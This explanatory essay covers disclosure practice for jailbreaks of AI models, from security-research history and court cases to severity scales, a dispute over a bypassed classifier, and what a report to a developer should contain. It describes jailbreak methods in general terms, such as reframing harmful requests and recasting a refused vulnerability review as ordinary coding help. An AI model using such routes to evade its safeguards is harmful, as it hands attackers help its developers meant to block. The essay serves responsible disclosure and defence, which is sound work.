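# Publishing attacks on AI systems: when to tell the developer, how developers respond, and what to make public

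## How security research arrived at its disclosure rules

Companies that develop AI systems try to prevent their misuse. They train chatbots to refuse to help with tasks such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and they add filters in case the training fails. Researchers regularly find ways past these safeguards. Here, an attack is a repeatable method of making a system do what its developer meant to prevent, and the developer is whoever maintains the system and can change it. A jailbreak is an attack that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anyone who discovers an attack has to decide whom to tell, how long to keep quiet and how much to publish.

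Computer security researchers have argued over the same decisions for more than thirty years, and people who work on AI have adopted much of their vocabulary and many of their habits. Security researchers mostly speak of vulnerabilities, while people who work on AI often prefer the broader term "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any set of conditions that allows a violation of a system's safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed.

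### Three positions

The oldest position is secrecy, in which the finder tells nobody, or only the developer, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw. This protects users only until someone else finds it. A developer who expects no publicity also has little reason to pay for a repair, and users who do not know about the flaw cannot protect themselves.

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. Its supporters accept that attackers will read them too. They believe that capable attackers often know about the flaw already, that administrators who hear of it can switch off the affected program or watch for intruders, and that public embarrassment gets flaws fixed faster than a private report does.

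Under coordinated disclosure, formerly often called responsible disclosure, whoever finds a flaw first reports it privately to the developer, then publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. The waiting period, or embargo, is meant to let users get the fix before attackers get the details. The agreed date pressures the developer to act, which secrecy alone would not. This approach assumes that a fix is possible and reaches users in time.

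Which position protects people best depends on the technology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the main factors. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the flaw anyway, or if they lack the skill to use what they read. It helps defenders considerably if an effective remedy exists and can be distributed cheaply. Most of these factors favor publishing flaws in ordinary software. Developers can often write a patch (a change that stops the reported attack from working) within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other people are also likely to find the same flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from a key that opens one door. Its author conceded that there was no simple remedy short of replacing the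 system, so landlords had much less to gain from reading the paper than software users have from the publication of a flaw.

### From locks to mailing lists

The argument over disclosure began with locks. At the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs set out to show that the best English locks could not keep a skilled man out. The English had thought their locks "as impregnable as Gibraltar", according to a newspaper report reprinted in Cabinet (2006). The firm of Bramah had long displayed a padlock in its shop window and, according to Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021), offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it without the key. Bramah gave Hobbs, who was in London to represent a rival lockmaker, thirty days. According to Lockwiki's *Alfred Charles Hobbs*, he opened the lock after 24 days, and when the judges suspected a fluke,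 he locked and unlocked it again with the same home-made key. The firm protested that he had used a trick or been lucky, or that the lock was damaged.

People then argued over whether anyone should discuss such weaknesses in print. Andrew Moshirnia's law article *No Security Through Obscurity* traces the case for openness to an 1853 reply to people who feared that books on locks would create burglars. The reply's writer argued that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Thirty years later Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote on military ciphers, applied a similar idea to design, holding that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in a moment but cannot easily replace a whole system whose workings have leaked.

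Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on secrecy. Nearly all the modern disputes are about a problem it doesn't cover, which is what someone should do after finding a weakness in a system that millions of people already use.

Security research's disclosure rules began as a response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled several thousand computers on the early internet in November 1988. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC took in reports of flaws, passed them to the software's vendors, and issued public advisories, generally once a fix was ready. People who reported flaws later complained that vendors delayed acting on the reports and that CERT/CC let them. An article in the magazine of USENIX, an association of computing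 professionals, divided warnings into three classes and placed advisories from CERT/CC and similar bodies in the vaguest. These advisories often had too little detail for administrators to fix the flaws themselves. The article's author blamed vendors for full disclosure and called their openness to people who reported flaws "more of a myth than anything".

The outlet for this frustration was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, according to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. Subscribers posted the details of flaws for everyone to read, sometimes with a working program that demonstrated them. Bugtraq and a later list named Full Disclosure were meant to give administrators early warning, according to eWeek's *When to Shed Light*. Many posters also wanted to educate the industry. In the Bugtraq post *full disclosure and vendor education*, Antonomasia (1999) described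 suppliers who did not understand customers' bug reports, and concluded that "the lower end is a menace". Larger companies tended instead to call reported flaws theoretical. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reports that the hacker group L0pht mocked Microsoft for this with the motto that they had been "making the theoretical practical since 1992". On the researchers' side, the same article reports that Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher, gave Microsoft 24 hours' notice before he published a flaw that could let an attacker read and write files on a user's computer.

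Critics who argued that full disclosure caused break-ins pointed to three security holes for which CERT/CC had counted the intrusions, all of which came after publication. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein (2004) replied on Bugtraq that this order of events did not prove causation, and that most of the intrusions came months or years after the details were out. He had a point, but the delay does not show that full disclosure was harmless. It suggests that many users were slow to install fixes, in which case the details stayed useful to attackers for a long time. Three holes are also weak evidence for a general rule.

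### Deadlines

The compromise took shape in 2000, when a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy posted a disclosure policy, RFPolicy, to Bugtraq. Its second version, which Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* summarises, gave a software maker five working days to reply to the person who reported a bug. The finder could publish if the maker didn't reply, but was expected to wait if the maker kept in touch while working on a repair. Much of RFPolicy concerned courtesy between the two sides, and it treated failure to reply as the main offence.

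In October 2000, CERT/CC stopped waiting for vendors and announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation or an especially serious threat. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (CERT/CC, 2000) says that 45 days was already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. It also defends publishing before a fix is available, on the grounds that other people routinely discover and disclose flaws before the vendor is ready. This had been the central argument of the finders who accused CERT/CC of indulging vendors.

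Private coordination also had a weakness, because each additional company told about a flaw could leak it. In March 2003 a member of the Full Disclosure mailing list posted three of CERT/CC's reports before patches were available for the newly revealed flaws. One report concerned a code library used in Unix-based products from Sun Microsystems and several other vendors. eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* dates the leak of that report to 16 March and its official release to 19 March, so users were exposed for three days to a flaw whose details anyone could read.

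Vendors and finders next argued over the term "responsible disclosure." Microsoft and other vendors had long used it approvingly to mean that the finder should wait for the patch before publishing. Finders took it to imply that anyone who lost patience and published sooner was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, which led to another argument about responsibility. The next month Microsoft announced that it would use the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead. Microsoft conceded less than the new name suggests, since it still asked finders to withhold the details until a fix was ready unless attacks were already under way.

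From 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gave every developer 90 days and then published, without negotiating the date. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, over Microsoft's objections. Weeks later it added a 14-day grace period for developers with a fix on the way. One advantage of a fixed deadline over case-by-case negotiation was that developers could no longer hope to gain time by arguing. The lengths of such deadlines have since changed, and AI developers and researchers now set their own.

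Meanwhile, standards bodies and governments adopted coordinated disclosure. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, describes how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories, but leaves the disclosure deadline to the parties. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists where coordinated disclosure has since entered law or official guidance. American civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, the US Food and Drug Administration expects medical device makers to have a disclosure process, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run one.

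Software makers also began paying outsiders to report flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. Netscape ran an early one for its browser in 1995; Google opened its own in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. Some years before Google's, two security firms had begun buying flaws from independent finders and passing them to the software makers, through programmes called iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative. According to Krebs on Security's *Firm to Release Database & Web Server 0days* (2010), these two supplied 62 of the roughly 175 flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2009. Bounties gave finders a reason other than goodwill to report flaws privately. They also let the payer set conditions, which in some AI bounties include a non-disclosure agreement.

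### Two papers in court

Courts do not have to follow these rules. In two cases involving researchers from Radboud University in Nijmegen, a company asked a court to block publication of a scientific paper after the authors had reported their findings privately and waited.

The first concerned the Mifare Classic, a chip used in access passes and public transport cards, including London's Oyster card. According to Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), a group under Professor Bart Jacobs demonstrated the chip's weaknesses in March 2008, and the university at once told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, in confidence. The university says the researchers held back the details, sent NXP the finished article in June and planned to publish in October. *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) noted that the article, "Dismantling MIFARE Classic", would contain the chip's secret encryption algorithm and the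 flaws in it. NXP objected and, Computable reported, turned down the university's offer to let an arbitrator set the publication date. In July it went to court in Arnhem, where the judge imposed a gag until the ruling.

NXP's best argument was that it needed more time. Its director Fred Rausch complained, in DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008), that the article would appear before the company could take extra security measures. Christophe Duverne, a senior vice-president, told Tech Monitor that this was unlike a software hack, for which a company can issue a patch immediately. He was right that a chip in a plastic card can't be patched that way, and Shevlane and Dafoe would later single out this condition.

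On 18 July 2008 the court allowed the article to be published, holding that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008). The judge gave weight to science in a democratic society and to the public's need to know about a product's shortcomings so that someone could act on them. The university said he also found that the researchers had acted with due care. The court said NXP's damage came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", as quoted by Silicon Semiconductor. The group presented the paper at a conference in Spain that October, as planned.

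Five years later an English court reached the opposite decision. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege planned to present *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2013) at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2013. The paper described the algorithm and weaknesses of Megamos Crypto, the system in many car keys that lets the engine start. They had notified the chip's maker, EM Microelectronic, in November 2012, nine months before the symposium. The French group Thales had designed the algorithm, EM built it into a chip, Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen put the immobiliser into millions of cars (Communications of the ACM, 2013). EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen sued after learning of the paper only on 23 May 2013.

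In *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), Mr Justice Birss considered the same Article 10 and accepted that a court should be "exceedingly slow" to restrain publication before a trial unless the claimant would probably win. He thought that Thales and Volkswagen probably would, because of where the algorithm had come from. The researchers had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a product for car-key work that a Bulgarian firm sold for €1,000. English law may well permit a buyer to take a legitimate product apart and learn its secrets, but the judge found this product's origins "murky" and held that the researchers had made too little effort to find out whether the firm had obtained the algorithm lawfully. Publishing it would therefore probably be a breach of confidence. He dismissed the researchers' talk of responsible disclosure as self-justification. He gave more weight to the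 risk of widespread car theft than to academic freedom, and on 25 June ordered them to leave the sensitive parts out of their paper.

That last remark annoyed the profession. Communications of the ACM quoted Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, of Royal Holloway, University of London, as saying that the decision showed no clear understanding of responsible disclosure as a term of art. Researchers used the term to mean private notice followed by publication on a set date, whether or not the fix was ready, but the judge saw keeping to that date as a refusal to be reasonable. Ross Anderson of Cambridge objected that thieves would carry on regardless. *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper* (Cluley, 2015) reports that, according to the researchers, the program containing the algorithm had been available on the internet since 2009, which gives the critics some support.

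Because of the injunction, Verdult and colleagues withdrew the paper, and Verdult gave a symposium talk that left out the paper's technical core. They also posted a cryptographic hash of the final text, a short digital fingerprint that anyone could later check against the paper. The hash proved, without revealing the contents, that they had finished the work in 2013. In August 2015 the symposium's organisers printed the paper in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings, which King and Henderson (2015) introduced in *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*. The printed version omitted one sentence, which Verdult told Bloomberg described a component of the chip's calculations. He said that removing it made the attack much harder to recreate.

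After two years of silence, the paper was therefore published with one sentence removed. It is harder to say what repairs the delay led to. In the closing statement quoted by SOLV (2015), the researchers wrote that they understood measures had been taken against the two attacks that depended on badly configured chips. But The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* described the weakness in the cipher itself as unfixed.

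The two courts ruled differently partly because the facts differed. The Dutch researchers had dealt with the manufacturer throughout, whereas in the case before Birss the algorithm was of doubtful origin and the carmaker had heard of the problem three months before the conference. Researchers can address both issues by recording where their materials came from and asking who else, further down the supply chain, depends on the faulty part. It is less certain whether such cases deter people from security research altogether. Researchers writing in Lawfare pointed out that most of what the field knows about legal risk is professional "folklore". The first qualitative study of researchers' own experiences, by Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas, dates only from 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, from the researcher-protection project disclose.io.

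### What is different about a jailbreak

AI developers were borrowing from these rules by 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe noted that OpenAI's critics also argued from computer security. Two master's students who rebuilt the model, for example, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month. A jailbreak resembles a software vulnerability more closely than a whole model does, but the resemblance has limits, which follow from how developers protect a model.

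The first layer of protection is training. After a model has learned to produce text, the developer trains it further on examples and feedback that reward it for refusing dangerous requests. The model's tendency to refuse is then stored somewhere in billions of numerical parameters, where nobody can read it as a rule. The developer may also add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. This layer is quicker to repair because the developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model.

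The third layer is a set of limits on the API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model. The developer decides what a customer may send, how often, and how much information about the model's inner workings comes back with the answer. In an early case, an outsider who collected enough scores from an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint could train a copy of the filter. Cattell and colleagues report that the remedy was to limit the information the interface gave out. All of this works only while the developer runs the system. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, can run it without the classifiers or any interface limits.

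A jailbreak may have to defeat one of these layers or all of them, and no single line of code is at fault. A classic software bug, by contrast, is a mistake at a definite place in the code. If a programmer forgot to check the length of an input, the patch adds the check. Cattell and colleagues write that fixing a machine-learning model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or even redefining its purpose. There is also no clear line between a model that someone has exploited and one that has merely made a mistake. A developer can therefore block the exact wording in a report while the method behind it still works.

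Attacks on AI models also succeed only with some probability, whereas a software exploit against an unpatched machine usually gives the same result each time. A model can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, because it normally picks its words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of one per cent, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in three hundred. A repair that halves the success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, which makes little difference to an attacker with an automated script. The finder and the developer can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a flaw is real, or whether a repair has removed it.

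Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to illustrate which flaws are worth reporting. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the filter's maker, but a report of an easy procedure for getting messages past the filter is useful. The definition of an attack includes the word "repeatable" for the same reason.

Finally, one attack method often works on several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues cite an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an example of a flaw that can affect many general-purpose systems at once. Software flaws can also affect many products, as the library flaw that leaked in 2003 did, but those products shared a piece of code that its maintainer could correct for everyone. Competing AI models have broadly similar training data and training methods but no such shared component, so each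 developer has to find its own fix, and one company's fix doesn't protect another's customers. If the finder publishes as soon as the first developer is ready, the others are in the position that Volkswagen complained of.

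## Judging how serious a finding is

Anyone who gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards should have blocked first has to decide whether they have found a new flaw, which calls for a private report, or another demonstration of a weakness that developers already know about. It helps to ask whether the method is new, whether it works repeatedly, what it gives attackers that they could not get elsewhere, and how many tasks and models it affects. The later questions take more work to answer. A literature search may settle the first and a few dozen repetitions the second, but the third takes someone who knows the attackers' field, and the fourth takes tests on several companies' products.

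### Known methods, current models

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a language model to write manipulative requests and used it to attack three leading models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The attacker had one conversation of up to ten rounds with each model for each of five harmful objectives. Three AI judges rated every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help). A conversation counted as a jailbreak once at least two judges rated an answer 4 or higher. Four of the fifteen conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

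Owiredu-Ashley did not tell any of the three companies before he published. He reasoned that he had found no new technical vulnerability, because the attacker had succeeded by presenting requests in ways that earlier papers had described. He still left the successful prompts out of the paper because their exact wording might help attackers.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. Wording that would help an attacker would also help the developer who has to block it, and sending it to three companies would have taken little effort. An old method's success against a particular model can also be news to the developer. Developers change their safety training between releases, and their staff may have thought the latest round had fixed the problem. Not telling the developers probably did little harm in this case, since the models had produced a fake academic abstract, a phishing email and a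 simple program for flooding a network with traffic, all of which people can produce without AI.

Relying on known methods doesn't always make a finding minor, though, because known methods can do more harm in combination. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests) in two of the four leading models tested. It is more useful to ask whether the developer would learn anything from the report that it could act on.

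*ADVERSA* does not answer the second question. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, and he warns that one conversation for each pairing of objective and model is too few to draw stable conclusions about any of the models. Because jailbreaks succeed only some of the time, one success is weak evidence of how often an attack works. Even a long run of failures does not prove that an attack never works. If the true success rate is ten per cent, thirty attempts in a row will all fail about four per cent of the time. Reporting the number of attempts as well as the number of successes helps the developer tell a reliable method from a lucky one.

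The judges' ratings don't answer the third question either, because they measured how fully a model complied. A phishing email that any fluent writer could compose can earn the top mark. *ADVERSA* provides slight evidence on the fourth question, since the same way of presenting one request worked on both Claude and Gemini. That was a reason to tell both companies about it.

Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, and a universal jailbreak can help with each of them. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, that his team had found universal jailbreaks in every leading system it tested, so finding one no longer shows that a system is weaker than others. But getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and on some models the time needed rose from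 ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A finder who records how long the search took therefore gives the developer useful evidence of severity.

### A draft scale

Ordinary software has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which lets a finder and a vendor discuss a flaw in the same terms. AI developers had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks, and it scores each finding on four axes.

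| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing that available tools can't already do |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | Many different ones | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Works within a try or two, with little skill | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
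| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at handling AI models. Capability gain is lower if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could weed out. A jailbreak that only a very experienced prompter can reproduce may still give that person expert-level hacking help, so it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

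The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. Adding the scores is therefore reasonable, because adding on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, and a technique that is twice as useful to twice as many attackers is about four times as dangerous. If the capability gain is zero, however, the assessor stops scoring and records the finding as level 0, no matter how broad, easy or public the technique is.

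Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already produced something grave, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no fix in sight; or the finding is much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from calculating an awkward result and then arguing it down.

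Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in logging software used by a great many programs. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could, the finding would have been serious, because the attacker would have gained a way into countless systems that nobody was yet defending. Getting a present-day model to find the same flaw would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker would gain nothing. Since the score depends on what other tools can do at the time, a severity level should include a date. A grade from last year may be too high for a finding that has since become commonplace.

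A finding's score can also rise over time, because the scale includes discoverability. A technique scores zero on that axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum once it is public, even though the model has not changed. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but if developers fix the highest-scoring findings first, someone who reports privately and stays quiet could wait longer for a fix than someone who posts the same finding on social media.

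Owiredu-Ashley decided not to report his jailbreaks because the methods were already public, but that same fact would raise their severity on the CJS scale. Both judgements can be right, because a publicly known method may teach the developer little, yet attackers can use it immediately.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic drafted the scale after its new public model was off the market for nineteen days because of a jailbreak report. In April 2026 the company had given selected organisations a model called Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work and made Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, available to everyone.

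SC Media reported that Fable 5's cyber classifiers worked in two stages. The first screened the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second made the final decision on anything flagged. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers also deliberately blocked a wide band of requests that were probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A user could therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, and much of the later argument was about whether that counts as a serious jailbreak.

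According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. The company said the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that didn't depend on Mythos's special abilities.

Researchers at Amazon also found a way past the safeguards. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate the finding, since it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, in line with coordinated disclosure. But on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary,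 Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of the following day conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department sent the formal directive at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national from using the two models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'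 nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The best description of the Amazon report by someone outside the two companies comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the ISO standard on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got it to deal with the flaws by making an ordinary programming request and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work and argues that removing the ability would make the model worse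 at repairing software.

Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their argument that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings. But Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about the jailbreak, though it is good evidence of what the profession thought of the order.

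Anthropic's own tests are more informative. The company reported that less capable models, including its Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail that Anthropic's 12 June statement left out. Every model in the comparison could do the same, down to Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker could have used an unrestricted product to get everything the Amazon researchers obtained, so the capability gain was close to zero.

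But the comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Weaker models could find those, so they were a poor test of whether the technique might also have gotten the model to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but a skeptic would want to see the technique fail to produce such flaws when tried on harder code.

Officials started with what the underlying model could do. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They also reasoned, CyberScoop reported, that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of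 seriousness" at Anthropic. The two sides were thus partly assessing different things, since Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced and the government looked at what it might produce.

The order may also have had causes unrelated to the jailbreak. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over military use of Anthropic's models. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, questioned whether security concerns alone explained this one. The order is therefore a poor guide to how severe the finding was.

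Talks in Washington reached an impasse within days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The figure does not show how well the classifier works against variations on the technique. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

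Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. If she and Anthropic are right that the original finding gave attackers nothing new, then overstating its severity also did harm, because the patch made the product worse for defenders to close a gap that hardly mattered.

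Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published this paraphrase of CAISI's opinion on the day the controls ended, and it doesn't include CAISI's view of how serious the Amazon finding was.

Amazon has said little about its part. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections, and that the latest version gives adversaries no significant new abilities. She said the safeguards' most important purpose is to keep adversaries away from "deep vulnerability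 research." Her post doesn't describe the original report or Jassy's calls, so it's unclear from the post whether Amazon considered the finding serious enough to justify the government's response.

### Who does the grading

Throughout the dispute, the company with the most to lose from a high severity grade ran the tests that pointed to a low one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this a general problem. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They object that developers grade jailbreaks in their own products, often using criteria that outsiders cannot see, and that one company might barely care about a finding that another treats as top severity. Developers also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Admitting that someone has found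 a universal jailbreak weakens that claim, so they have a reason to grade it as less serious.

The evidence that developers underrate the severity of findings comes mostly from the authors' own experience. Gleave's organisation finds that companies listen to its reports but dispute the severity and decide alone when to act. Nobody can check how common this is without published grades, and the lack of them is part of the complaint. Finders are biased the other way, because a high grade can bring them money or attention, so letting them decide the grade would lead to overrated findings instead.

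Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish criteria detailed enough for an expert in the relevant field to tell whether a finding is high severity. A finder who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the override would appear in published statistics, so a company that habitually undergraded findings would damage its reputation. They eventually want an independent clearinghouse to grade all reports by one standard.

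They welcome the CJS scale, which partly meets the first of these proposals, but it covers only cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic still used unpublished criteria for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule against lowering a score also does little about developers grading findings on their own systems, because it applies only after someone has scored the four axes. If a developer decides that the capability gain is zero, the finding is rated level 0 and the other axes are never scored.

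That first judgment most needs an outside check, which an appeal would provide. In the Fable 5 case, Moussouris came closest to an independent reviewer. She had the expertise and gave a clear opinion, but Anthropic had chosen her and supplied the report, so officials who distrusted the company had little reason to defer to her. An expert chosen by neither side could have run the Amazon technique on harder code and told both whether it reached anything that weaker models could not.

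## Reporting a finding to the developer

A developer's staff have to reproduce an attack before they can block it. They did not see the finder's conversation with the model, so a message that a chatbot explained how to make a weapon leaves them guessing which product the finder was using. Developers raised this problem when Longpre and colleagues consulted them about FLARE-AI, the common reporting form. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's program. To fix a flaw, developers want to know the model, the version, the access route and the location, since laws differ by place. Most existing forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box.

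A finder should record these details and the date during testing. A developer can retrain a safety classifier without renaming the model, so an attack that worked on Monday may fail by Friday.

### Showing that the attack works

The report also needs the exact steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic pays nothing through its public bug bounty for a report that its staff can't reproduce, and it requires a working demonstration of every flaw. OpenAI has begun to pay extra for good reports of software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the company reasons that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug, shows when someone can exploit it and proves its impact.

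The finder should also give the number of attempts and successes. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty sets a minimum success rate of 50 per cent for prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which an outsider plants text that takes control of someone else's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Twenty attempts are too few to establish whether an attack meets that threshold. Ten successes in twenty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, while fifty in a hundred narrow the range to roughly 40 to 60 per cent.

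The same minimum success rate would be too high for jailbreaks. A victim's agent may read the planted text only once, but people who jailbreak a model from their own accounts can repeat the request all day, so a jailbreak that works one time in twenty is still worth reporting.

To show impact, the finder has to explain how the model's answers would help an attacker. OpenAI rejects reports of jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. The four axes of the CJS scale are a convenient outline for explaining impact. A specialist needs to see enough of the model's output to judge it, but the finder can black out the most dangerous details, as Barton-Cooper did when he reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to xAI.

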